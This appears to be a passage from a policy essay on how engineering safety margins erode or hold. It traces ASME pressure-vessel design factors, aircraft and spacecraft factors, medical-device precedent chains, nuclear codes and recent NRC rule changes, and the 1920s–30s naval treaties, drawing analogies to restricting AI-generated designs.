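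The code limits the stress in a vessel's wall to the tensile strength of the metal, T (the stress at which it breaks), divided by a design factor, F. A simple thin-walled cylinder of radius R that holds a pressure P therefore needs a wall of thickness

t = PRF/T

The thickness is proportional to F. For a steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and a vessel that needed a 50 mm wall under the original factor, the three values that ASME has used give:

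| Design factor | Allowable stress | Wall thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,000 psi | 50 mm |
| 4 | 17,500 psi | 40 mm |
| 3.5 | 20,000 psi | 35 mm |

Reducing the margin from 4 to 3.5 raises the allowable stress by 14.3% and thins the wall by 12.5%. The full reduction from 5 to 3.5 thins it by 30%.

Some steels gain less because the code also limits stress to two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which metal starts to deform permanently, and the lower limit applies. A steel gets the full benefit of the last step only if its yield strength is at least three-sevenths (43%) of its tensile strength, and it gets no benefit if the ratio is below three-eighths. *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment* (Yukawa, 1990) states that tensile strength sets the limit for most of the carbon and low-alloy steels in ordinary vessels, so the full reduction is common.

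Accounts differ on when the design margin fell from 5 to 4. In their 1998 guide to the boiler rules, Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder write that the margin was cut during the Second World War to save steel (reprinted in part in Oland, Lower and Rose, *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study*, 2017). But the 1943 edition of the vessel rules, ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), still set the allowable stress at one-fifth of tensile strength. The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998) dates the margin of 4 to the 1950s.

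According to MIMFFS, a poster in the engineering forum thread *1946 ASME Sect 8*, the margin was 4 in 1944, returned to 5 in the 1946 code, and became 4 permanently in 1951. A forum post is a weak source, but this sequence fits both the 1943 edition and the later date. The poster had also asked ASME, which replied that it had no code cases (interim rulings between editions) from before the early 1970s. The documents that would explain the wartime change may be lost.

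If the sequence given on the forum is right, ASME reversed its emergency measure, then adopted the measure permanently about five years later. By then engineers would have had only a few years' experience with vessels built to the lower factor, and a vessel can stay in service for decades.

ASME also reduced margins other than the tensile factor. Bernstein and Yoder report that around 1970 it raised the fraction of long-term creep strength that designers could use from 0.6 to 0.67. (Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under load.) From the late 1970s it also raised the usable fraction of yield strength from five-eighths to two-thirds. In 1996 ASME asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a group close to its own committees, whether it could safely lower the tensile factor again, and the council said it could. ASME allowed the higher stresses for some materials through code cases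 in mid-1998, and for ordinary vessels generally from July 1999.

### Better engineering or foreign competition

According to *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (The Hendrix Group Reporter, 2000), ASME justified the 1999 change by citing half a century of progress in steelmaking, fracture toughness, welding and inspection. The Welding Research Council's bulletin also covers burst tests, failure data and comparisons with foreign codes.

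The code has long allowed engineers to use less metal when they know more about a component. Heating boilers keep a safety factor of 5 while nuclear components have 3, because the code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. On this view, a large factor makes up for what engineers don't know, so it should fall as they learn more.

Bernstein and Yoder say openly that the other motive was competition. Most countries did not apply a factor of about 4 to tensile strength, so their designers could use higher stresses based on yield strength alone. This put users of the ASME code at "a disadvantage in world markets". They write that this disadvantage led the code committees to reconsider the factor.

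The rivalry continued after the change. In 2004 the European Commission published a study comparing the ASME code with a European one, EN 13445, and ASME sponsored two papers in response, collected in ASME Standards Technology's *Comparison of Pressure Vessel Codes ASME Section VIII and EN13445* (2006). The Commission's study found that ASME's rules allowed welded vessels many more loading cycles than the European rules did, and concluded that ASME's rules were not cautious enough. One of the ASME papers found errors in that calculation and concluded that the two codes gave comparable results, though both sides had a commercial interest in the answer.

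Competition probably led the committees to reconsider the factor in 1996, and they then decided the matter on engineering grounds. Steel and welding had been improving since the 1940s without anyone lowering the factor, and the committees acted when foreign rivals could build thinner vessels. The decision could still have been right, since a factor of 4 may have wasted metal for decades. But competition affects which studies people pay for, because a manufacturer that is losing orders will ask for a study of whether the margin is too large, and nobody has a similar reason to ask whether it is too small.

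Bernstein and Yoder describe 3.5 as an initial step, after which ASME might lower the factor further or abolish it. The Welding Research Council's bulletin contains a second report on lower margins, which contributed to proposals for factors as low as 1.8 in Division 2, a part of the code that requires more analysis. For ordinary vessels under Division 1, however, the factor is still 3.5, according to *Allowable Stress*, a guide by the manufacturer Ward Vessel and Exchanger.

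### What the failure records show

Yukawa gives figures for accidents in the years before the change, from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors:

| Year | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 437 | 73 |
| 1985 | 269 | 78 |
| 1986 | 99 | 44 |
| 1987 | 44 | 5 |

Yukawa considers this a very good record for tens of thousands of vessels. Reporting was voluntary, though, and some of the accidents may have involved pipes or valves rather than vessels. Injuries fell by 90% in three years while the design factor stayed at 4, so something else caused the drop, perhaps chance or changes in reporting. With swings that large, a modest rise in accidents from thinner walls would be almost impossible to see in the yearly totals. It would be better to compare vessels built to a design factor of 3.5 with vessels of the same age and use built to 4.

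Inspections gave more reason for concern. In several kinds of service, such as tanks that remove air from boiler water, inspectors had found cracks in 30 to 50% of vessels. Few of these vessels had burst, and the margin may be part of the reason. The foreword to the 1943 rules listed deterioration in service among the things the margin was meant to cover. Better steelmaking reduces flaws in new vessels but doesn't stop corrosion. However, ASME had tightened its toughness requirements in 1987, which gives later vessels more protection against cracks.

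Outside engineers have also compared whole editions of the code. US pipeline regulators, whose rules refer to particular editions, commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to do this. Oland and colleagues compared the 2015 edition with that of 1992, when the factor was still 4, in enough detail to notice that in one kind of gas-pressure test, a Division 2 vessel could reach 81% of its yield strength when the limit was 80%. The laboratory's next study, *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022), used the 2007 edition as its baseline for boilers and vessels, and by then the factor was already 3.5. Each comparison is reasonable, but because the baseline moved, anyone who wants to compare 2021 with 1992 has to combine the two studies.

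### Indiana's refusal

When the factor fell, owners of old vessels saw an opportunity to keep running corroded ones at their original pressure. Suppose a vessel from 1970 needed a 40 mm wall under the factor of 4 and has since corroded to 36 mm. Under the old rule it must run at a lower pressure or go out of service. Under the new one it needs only 35 mm, so it passes without repair.

The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* prohibits calculations for an existing vessel from using a higher stress than the code allowed when the vessel was built. The board had expected many owners to use the new values to justify higher pressures, higher temperatures or thinned walls. It unanimously reaffirmed its position in March 2007.

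The refusal makes sense even if the 1999 change was right. ASME lowered the factor because manufacturers had better steel, welds and inspection, and a vessel built in 1970 doesn't have that steel or those welds. Bernstein and Yoder note that even for new vessels, some other authorities were reluctant to accept the higher stresses in the 1998 code cases, and others had no quick way to adopt them.

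### Why the aircraft factor stayed at 1.5

Aircraft designers have used the same main safety factor since the 1930s. American rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the limit load, the largest load expected in service. This factor isn't directly comparable with a vessel's 3.5, because it multiplies an extreme load, whereas the vessel's factor divides the strength of a material.

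The 1.5 factor was itself a relaxation of sorts. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, trace it to the 1920s, when American engineers generally assumed a factor of 2. Flight tests then showed that pilots were using more of the margin than expected. One fighter, the PW-9, was designed for a maximum of 12 g (12 times the force of gravity) but reached 9 g in flight, which left a factor of only 1.33. Aircraft were routinely flying at up to two-thirds of their design load without apparent harm. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and as a general rule in March 1934. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps's structural specification, later described the number as an opinion about what was typical of service flying.

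The safety factor nearly fell again in 1939. The head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps's engineering centre, believed the factor was the ratio of aluminium's breaking strength to its yield strength. The two were closer in newer alloys, so he considered a smaller factor. The idea went no further after someone explained to him that the factor covered many uncertainties, including fatigue, errors in stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

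Engineers still disagree about what the margin covers. In a NASA briefing, *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, Modlin and Zipay (2014) insist that it doesn't cover errors in analysis, and that its main purpose is to protect against loads above the limit. Such loads occurred in 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost engine power, rolled over and fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people on board experienced up to 5 g before the captain regained control.

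This helps explain why better engineering has not gradually reduced the factor. Designers know more about the aircraft because of better alloys and computer models, but storms are no weaker and pilots can still become disoriented. The improvements that ASME cited in 1999 would have been a poor argument for lowering a margin against overload.

Lowering the factor of safety also saves fairly little weight. Modlin and Zipay use a formula, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight varies with the factor raised to the power 0.604. Going from 1.5 to 1.4 would save 4% of the structural weight, and going to 1.25 would save 10.5%. By the same formula, a cut of 12.5%, the size of ASME's last step, would save 7.7%. Designers still had a strong motive to save weight in flight, and NASA spent about $50,000 for each pound it removed from the Space Shuttle. But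 they could do so without changing the factor, by tightening manufacturing tolerances, choosing better batches of metal or removing unnecessary caution from the predicted loads.

Manufacturers also had less to fear from rivals, because the factor was, according to Muller and Schmid, almost universally accepted. Users of the ASME code, by contrast, were competing with firms that didn't have to apply its tensile factor. This suggests that a design-space restriction will be easier to keep if the main competitors share it and if engineers can still improve their products within it.

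### Drift without a change of rule

A margin can also shrink when people copy a precedent and leave out its conditions. Modlin and Zipay trace the safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft to a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane. Engineers paired it with a separate factor of 1.1 on yield strength and meant the pair for that booster only. NASA's programmes later accepted 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.0, which adds no margin against yielding.

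Something similar happened with untested structures. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a safety factor of 2 could justify small modifications to military payloads without new tests, because the original payloads had already passed theirs. Use of the factor spread to other spacecraft, often as a general rule for untested structures.

American medical-device regulation builds precedent into its rules. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can usually sell a new device without a clinical trial if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That older device may have reached the market in the same way, in a chain of comparisons going back to products sold before the system began in 1976.

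*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces this ancestry for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the ancestors were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already stopped using. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA began to require direct evidence of safety and effectiveness for hips of this type.

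This could happen without the FDA lowering its standard, because small differences between successive designs can accumulate into a large one. If each design may differ from the last by a distance d, then n steps can lead as far as nd from the start. Competing firms' steps tend to add up in this way because the firms all want lighter, cheaper or more powerful products. If the steps went in random directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical distance would be only about d√n. A hundred steps of one unit would then lead about 10 units away instead of 100.

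Two further problems make the chain less reliable than calculated. A new device can combine features from two ancestors, and that combination has no record. A small change in form can also cause a large change in behaviour, as with the two altered tiles in the Princeton radio chip.

Gradual relaxation is a serious weakness in any restriction that permits whatever resembles an approved design. Hip makers took decades to move through their 95 devices. Suppose an AI generator proposes a turbine each week with blades that carry 1% more stress than the last approved version, and a certifier accepts each one as nearly the same. After a year, the stress is 1.01^52 times the original, or about 1.68 times.

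A regulator could prevent this by comparing every design with a fixed ancestor that has a long record of use, or by refusing to let a design serve as a precedent until it has a record of its own. If each design had to spend three years in service first, fifty years would allow only 16 steps, and users would have a chance to discover each design's faults before engineers built on it. Progress would be slower, and firms would press the regulator to shorten the wait.

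### Telling learning from erosion

A rule that can never loosen would stop engineers from using what they learn, so regulators need a way to tell a justified relaxation from a concession to pressure. Motive is a poor guide, since ASME's committees had a commercial reason and may still have been right. A better test is whether the same process ever tightens the rule. Bernstein and Yoder report that ASME's committees sometimes did so, lowering allowable stresses significantly because of new data on hot metal. If a body reviews its margins for decades and every review ends in a smaller margin, it probably isn't basing its decisions on evidence.

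The new knowledge should also concern the hazard the margin covers, and the product that gets the smaller margin should incorporate it. Better welding is relevant to a vessel that might crack at a weld, but not to an aircraft in a storm. The old vessels in Indiana don't meet the second condition, because only a new vessel can contain the better weld. The spacecraft factor doesn't meet it either, because later programmes adopted the lower number without the yield factor that came with it.

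When a committee relaxes a margin in small steps, it should have to defend the total reduction each time, using everything engineers have learned since the start. The last change to the vessel code allowed walls 12.5% thinner, but the total reduction from the original factor is 30%. Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what failure data would restore the old margin, and collect that data after the change. This is hard for rare disasters, which may not show up in the data until many of the weaker products are in use.

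These tests are harder to apply to an inspectability rule because "inspectable" isn't a number. A regulator could loosen the rule a great deal without changing its wording, by accepting shorter reviews or relying more on explanations written by AI. One way to measure the change would be to hide a known fault in each of a hundred designs and count how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 90 in the first year, and the regulator later admits stranger designs because reviewers have better tools. If reviewers still find about 90 in a hundred of the new designs, the relaxation was justified, but the rule has weakened if they find only 60. Like a proof or a guard, though, such a test can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

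## How nuclear codes held their margins, and what is now being revised

Since the 1960s, ASME has let designers of nuclear reactor vessels use a smaller design factor than makers of ordinary boilers use. In return, the designers must show in detail where the stresses in a vessel are and what causes them. This is a useful precedent for design-space restrictions because it ties the size of a safety margin to how well reviewers can understand the design.

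### A smaller factor in exchange for analysis

ASME's rules for ordinary vessels set the wall thickness from the main stress, the pull around the cylinder. Stress is higher in some places, such as where a curved end meets the wall, but the rules don't require designers to calculate it there. Instead, they allow for it through the design factor, which was 4 in the 1960s, and through limits on shape, such as a minimum radius for the curve.

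By then engineers could calculate many of these local stresses, and an ASME committee was looking for ways to allow higher stresses without reducing safety. *Criteria of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code for Design by Analysis* (ASME, 1969) explains that detailed analysis could replace "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge". Section III, the nuclear part of the code, therefore let designers use one-third of a metal's tensile strength instead of one-quarter, and two-thirds of its yield strength instead of five-eighths. For a steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi and a yield strength at least half that, the allowable stress rises from 17,500 to about 23,300 psi and the wall becomes 25% thinner.

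To earn the smaller factor, a designer has to sort the stresses by cause. Internal pressure produces primary stress, which doesn't ease when the metal stretches, so too much of it can burst the vessel. Secondary stress arises when one part restrains another, as when the inside of a wall is hotter than the outside, and a little stretching relieves it. Peak stress occurs at a notch or small hole and matters mainly because repeated loading can start a crack there. If S is the allowable stress, the main limits are:

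- primary stress averaged through the wall ≤ S
- primary stress including bending ≤ 1.5S
- primary plus secondary stress ≤ 3S

Suppose S is 140 megapascals (MPa). A pressure stress of 200 MPa through the wall breaks the rules. But a thermal stress of 200 MPa on top of a pressure stress of 130 MPa is acceptable, because the total of 330 MPa is below the limit of 420 MPa.

The 3S limit is based on how metal behaves under repeated strain. S is normally at most two-thirds of the yield strength, so 3S is at most twice the yield strength. Metal strained that far deforms permanently the first time, and when the load is removed, the surrounding structure squeezes it into compression. The next load has to undo that compression before it can stretch the metal, so the metal springs back from then on. Above the limit, it yields a little in every cycle.

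Designers also have to check for fatigue, which the ordinary rules did not specifically cover. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, engineers test specimens to find how many cycles they survive at each level of strain, then draw a design curve with a large allowance for scatter and other uncertainties. The curve uses either half the stress or one-twentieth of the cycles from the tests, whichever is stricter. For each type of loading i, the designer divides the expected number of cycles, nᵢ, by the number the curve allows, Nᵢ, and adds up the results:

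n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … ≤ 1

If a part will go through 200 of an allowed 1,000 heatings and 3,000 of an allowed 10,000 pressure swings, the fractions add up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the part passes because the total is below 1. Section III therefore reduced the general margin but added a large one for a specific hazard.

ASME writes that the new criteria "shifted the emphasis away from the use of standard configurations" and towards analysis. They relied less on designs being conventional and more on their being inspectable, so a designer could use an unfamiliar shape after accounting for its stresses. A regulator might approve an unusual design from an AI generator in the same way, provided the design is traceable.

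By the same reasoning, a regulator could allow a machine that nobody fully understands, rather than ban it, provided it was much stronger than an inspectable one would need to be. Firms would then have a reason to make their designs easier to follow. But this works only for hazards that extra strength can prevent, so it would not address misuse.

### What the analysis left out

The 1969 criteria list eight ways a vessel can fail, including bursting, fatigue and two kinds of corrosion damage, but the stress limits cover only some of them. ASME dealt with brittle fracture through the choice of material and made designers responsible for protecting against corrosion and radiation damage. The criteria did not yet cover metal hot enough to creep.

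In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding the pressure. No stress analysis of the original lid could have predicted the hole. The regulator had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which the regulator's own staff had wanted an inspection. Detailed analysis can justify a smaller margin against the hazards it covers, but people still have to look for hazards it leaves out.

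### Why the nuclear factor lasted

The factor for a reactor's main pressure parts is still 3. Division 2 of ASME's rules for ordinary vessels adopted the same factor and much the same analysis in 1968, but ASME cut the Division 2 factor to 2.4 in 2007. The difference may be partly technical, since the 1969 criteria note that nuclear vessels are difficult and sometimes impossible to inspect in service. The institutions around nuclear power probably mattered too.

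Federal regulations require reactor builders to use Section III and specify which editions they may follow. When ASME publishes a new edition, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, must adopt it before builders may use it, and can attach conditions. Both bodies would therefore have to approve a lower factor.

A company also needs the NRC's permission before it builds a power reactor. Nobody can hide a construction site of that size, so an unlicensed builder would almost certainly be caught and could lose the whole investment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established under the Atomic Energy Act, gives the NRC a second opinion on reactor hazards.

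Utilities had little to gain from a thinner vessel. For decades most of them had local monopolies, and state regulators set prices that covered their approved costs plus a return. A utility that paid for more steel could usually pass the cost on to its customers without losing any to a rival.

This makes the nuclear case weaker evidence that a restriction can survive competition. Many American states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, but utilities in the country ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. An owner can't save money by thinning a reactor vessel that is already in service, so even then competition put little pressure on the safety margin.

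The industry also began to police itself after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and about half the reactor core melted. The pressure vessel held, so the main lessons concerned training, instruments and management. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It evaluates each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies. INPO grades the plants and shares the results with the industry's chief executives, so a low grade embarrasses a plant's owner in front of other companies.

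The political scientist Joseph Rees called nuclear utilities "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book on INPO, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a major accident at any American plant. Each company therefore bears some of the harm the others cause and has a reason to watch them. Utilities in different regions also rarely competed for the same customers, so they could show each other their weaknesses, which makers of AI-designed chips would be much less willing to do.

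### The 2025 order and its reasons

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC, the order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050 while maintaining the country's reputation as a leader in nuclear safety. The agency had 18 months to issue final rules. That deadline passed in November 2026 with much of the work apparently still at the proposal stage.

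| Change | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New licensing framework for advanced reactors (Part 53) | March 2026 | Final, under an earlier law |
| Licensing framework for microreactors (Part 57) | May 2026 | Proposed |
| Overhaul of licensing, oversight and siting | July 2026 | Proposed |
| Removal of "as low as reasonably achievable" | July 2026 | Proposed |
| Changes to environmental review | July 2026 | Proposed |
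| Further overhaul of reactor rules | September 2026 | Proposed |
| Use of Energy and War Department authorisations | October 2026 | Final |
| Narrower advisory committee review | November 2026 | Issued, but open to comment until 17 December |

These changes mainly concern licensing, review and radiation dose, not the strength of pressure parts. The October rule, the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the order, does not change the factor of 3. The July overhaul would amend Part 50, which contains the requirement to use Section III, so it could affect how the code applies even if ASME never changes the factor.

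One reason for the hurry is competition over AI. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that Trump wants to quadruple nuclear production because data centres and AI are driving up demand for electricity. In its radiation proposal, the NRC also lists global competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI among the factors that "demand urgent action". Such competition can therefore put pressure on safety rules even in an industry that only supplies AI developers with power.

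### Dropping ALARA

American radiation rules limit doses to 5 rem a year for radiation workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public. Even below those limits, plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA.

ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and no dose is completely safe. On this model, ten people who each receive 0.1 rem face the same total risk as one person who receives 1 rem. Suppose a regulator values avoiding one rem of collective dose at $5,000. A shield that prevents 100 rem is then worth up to $500,000, so a plant should buy it for $200,000 but not for $2 million.

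The NRC argues that people have often applied ALARA without a reasonable stopping point. Plants vary widely in how much they will pay to avoid a given dose, and they generally pay far more than the agency's benchmark. The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as doses rise towards the limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered clarifying "reasonable" instead, but concluded that this would probably not solve the problem.

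Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said that the agency was "not lowering the standard for safety" (NRC (2026)). The NRC's proposal would keep the basic annual dose limits, but it would let workers exceed some of them under a planned extension, as long as they stayed below a multi-year limit. Existing rules already allow some planned exposures above the workers' annual limit. The proposal would also allow case-by-case variances from the public limits.

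The proposal would also raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 10 millirem a year, about the dose from a chest X-ray, to 25. McDermott explains that the standard applies to an imaginary person living at a nuclear plant's property line. The NRC expects real doses to be far lower, since people live farther away. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said this change could raise permitted doses while staying below the overall cap. He wants the NRC to improve ALARA instead of abolishing it, and argues that critics wrongly think it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost.

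Some radiation experts see merit on both sides. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave the example of a worker who wears full protective equipment to avoid a small dose. The equipment slows the worker down and may cause heat stress that does more harm than the radiation would. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, agreed that the rule could be hard to apply. She had expected the NRC to clarify it, but was open to being convinced that the graded approach would work as well.

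Higley also worried about keeping the worker limit at 5 rem a year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year over five years, or 10 rem in total, while the American limit allows up to 25 rem over the same period. According to McDermott, the NRC had earlier decided against matching the lower limit, partly because workers were already receiving lower doses. ALARA is one reason their doses were lower, so if the NRC removes it, the argument for leaving the limit at 5 rem becomes weaker.

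Doses may stay low without ALARA, because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive, and INPO compares plants on the total dose their workers receive. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said companies would continue to reduce doses. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC expects existing licensees to comply with the new rule without changing their programmes. Doses are harder to predict at new companies, which have fewer established habits and more reason to save money.

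The NRC estimates savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, plus just under $1 million for federal and state regulators. Either ALARA costs much less than its critics suggest, or most of the benefit would come from effects the agency couldn't quantify. Nieh expects little change at large existing reactors, but thinks clearer requirements could help companies design and build small ones faster.

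It is also unclear what the NRC has learned that justifies the change. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold model and end ALARA, explaining that ALARA requires reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC still accepts that description but gives more weight to uneven enforcement and to uncertainty about the effects of low doses. Those effects are uncertain because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, which would make a small increase caused by radiation very hard to detect, but the NRC already knew this in 2021.

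Not all the evidence has favoured looser rules. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements concluded in 2018 that the science had not changed enough to significantly affect its recommended limits, except possibly for the lens of the eye. It had already recommended cutting the yearly limit for the eye from 15 rem to 5. The NRC calls those findings preliminary and would keep the current limit. This looks more like a response to political pressure than to new knowledge, judging by the tests that help distinguish learning from erosion in pressure-vessel codes. The NRC could still be right that ALARA is too vague.

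A rule requiring AI designs to be inspectable would face a similar complaint, because "inspectable" is as much a matter of judgement as "reasonably achievable". Developers could object that one reviewer rejects designs that another would approve. A regulator could respond by setting a fixed test, such as the share of planted faults that reviewers find. But if the test required reviewers to find 80% of the faults, firms might stop improving their explanations at that point, and ALARA was meant to prevent firms from stopping at a limit in this way.

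### Licensing and outside review

The NRC's July licensing proposal is 553 pages long and covers how companies site, build, operate and dismantle reactors, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It could save the NRC and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nieh said it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". In September the NRC proposed another broad overhaul to cut outdated requirements and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility, according to Newsroom America.

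One of the July changes would redefine "construction" so that companies need a licence only for building work that affects safety, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC proposes changes to reactor licensing regs* (2026). A developer could then do more work before getting a licence, which makes sense for a car park or an office. But a company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a site has more to lose if the NRC rejects its reactor, and will press harder for approval.

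People outside the industry would also have less scope to object. The proposal on environmental reviews would limit challenges in licensing hearings to radiological effects within the NRC's authority, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It would also exempt more types of decision, including licence renewals and construction permits, from full environmental review. Some challenges cause delay without making a plant safer, but outsiders sometimes raise problems that an applicant and a regulator have come to accept, as the pilots' union did over Boeing's anti-ice system.

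In November the NRC issued a rule directing its advisory committee to concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC issued it as a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless the agency receives significant objections. The investment writer Michael Gayed reports in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026) that the comment period runs until 17 December.

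It makes sense to focus scarce experts on unfamiliar designs, and a design-space restriction would do much the same. But somebody has to decide what counts as novel before the experts have looked at it, and a design that seems ordinary can behave in unexpected ways. Gayed also reports that the rule ends mandatory committee review for 85 licence renewals. Those reactors have decades of operating experience, but they are also aging, and corrosion in service nearly breached the vessel at Davis-Besse. NRC staff would still review the renewals, so the rule removes only a second opinion.

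### Reactors outside the usual licence

A company can also build a test reactor under Energy Department authority instead of an NRC licence. A companion order, Executive Order 14301, set a goal for three such reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

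Four reactors reached criticality by the 4 July deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 (Department of Energy, 2026). Deployable Energy's Unity was third (Patel, 2026), and Aalo Atomics' reactor was fourth, early on 4 July (World Nuclear News, 2026). By early August, Oklo had started a fifth, the Groves Isotope Test Reactor in Texas.

The programme shows that a government that wants new reactors can get them running quickly. It also creates a conflict, because the department that authorises the reactors is trying to meet a political deadline for starting them. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott, so its reactors are not subject to a principle that still applies to NRC licensees.

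The October rule now lets a company that wants to sell a reactor commercially cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) as evidence that the design's safety features work. Jeremy Bowen, who directs the NRC's Office of Advanced Reactors, said the agency would build on a thorough test by either department, "not repeat it".

Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to review only the risks arising from the new commercial use, not those the departments had already addressed. The final rule is more cautious because, according to the NRC, applicants must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies its requirements and address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. After receiving 136 comments, the agency also made clear that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according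 to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule was due to take effect around the end of November.

How much this weakens review depends on what the tests covered. The Energy Department describes the Antares, Valar and Aalo runs as zero-power demonstrations, in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat. Such a run can confirm that the physicists calculated the core's behaviour correctly, but not that the cooling system works at full power or that the metal will withstand years of heat, pressure and radiation. A company that relied on one of these runs would still have to prove those things by analysis or further tests.

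## Design limits agreed between rival states

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to an American company, but no regulator has that power over a foreign navy. Rival states keep to a shared design limit only while each prefers it to a race, as in the repeated game with a detection lag. Two sets of treaties show how long such agreements can last. From 1922 to 1936 the main naval powers limited the weight and guns of their warships, and from 1994 to 2009 the United States and Russia had to let each other read the data from their long-range missile tests.

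### Tons and inches

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped the total weight of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It also limited individual ships. Two treaties signed in London changed these limits, one in 1930 (text in NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) and one in 1936 (text in NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*).

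| Type of ship | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | No new ones before 1937, with exceptions for France and Italy | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if a 1922 signatory stayed out) |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons (two could reach 33,000), 8-inch guns | Carriers under 10,000 tons now count too | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Total tonnage capped for three countries | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
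| Submarine | No limit | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

A ship weighs more with full fuel tanks, so the negotiators had to define what counted toward its weight. Their measure, "standard displacement", included the ship's crew, weapons and supplies but excluded fuel and reserve water for the boilers. To prevent evasion through other countries, they also barred signatories from building oversized warships for non-signatories or transferring their own warships to a foreign navy.

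Japan accepted a smaller fleet under the Washington Naval Treaty partly because the treaty also restrained the United States, a richer rival. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the head of Japan's delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return.

The limits made the navies cancel ships they had already ordered or started. The United States gave up six battleships of about 43,000 tons each, and Britain gave up four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each. Japan dropped plans for ships with 18-inch guns. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides by a wargame publisher, puts the total scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons, including old ships. Between the signing of the treaty and the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan started only two battleships,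 the British Nelson and Rodney.

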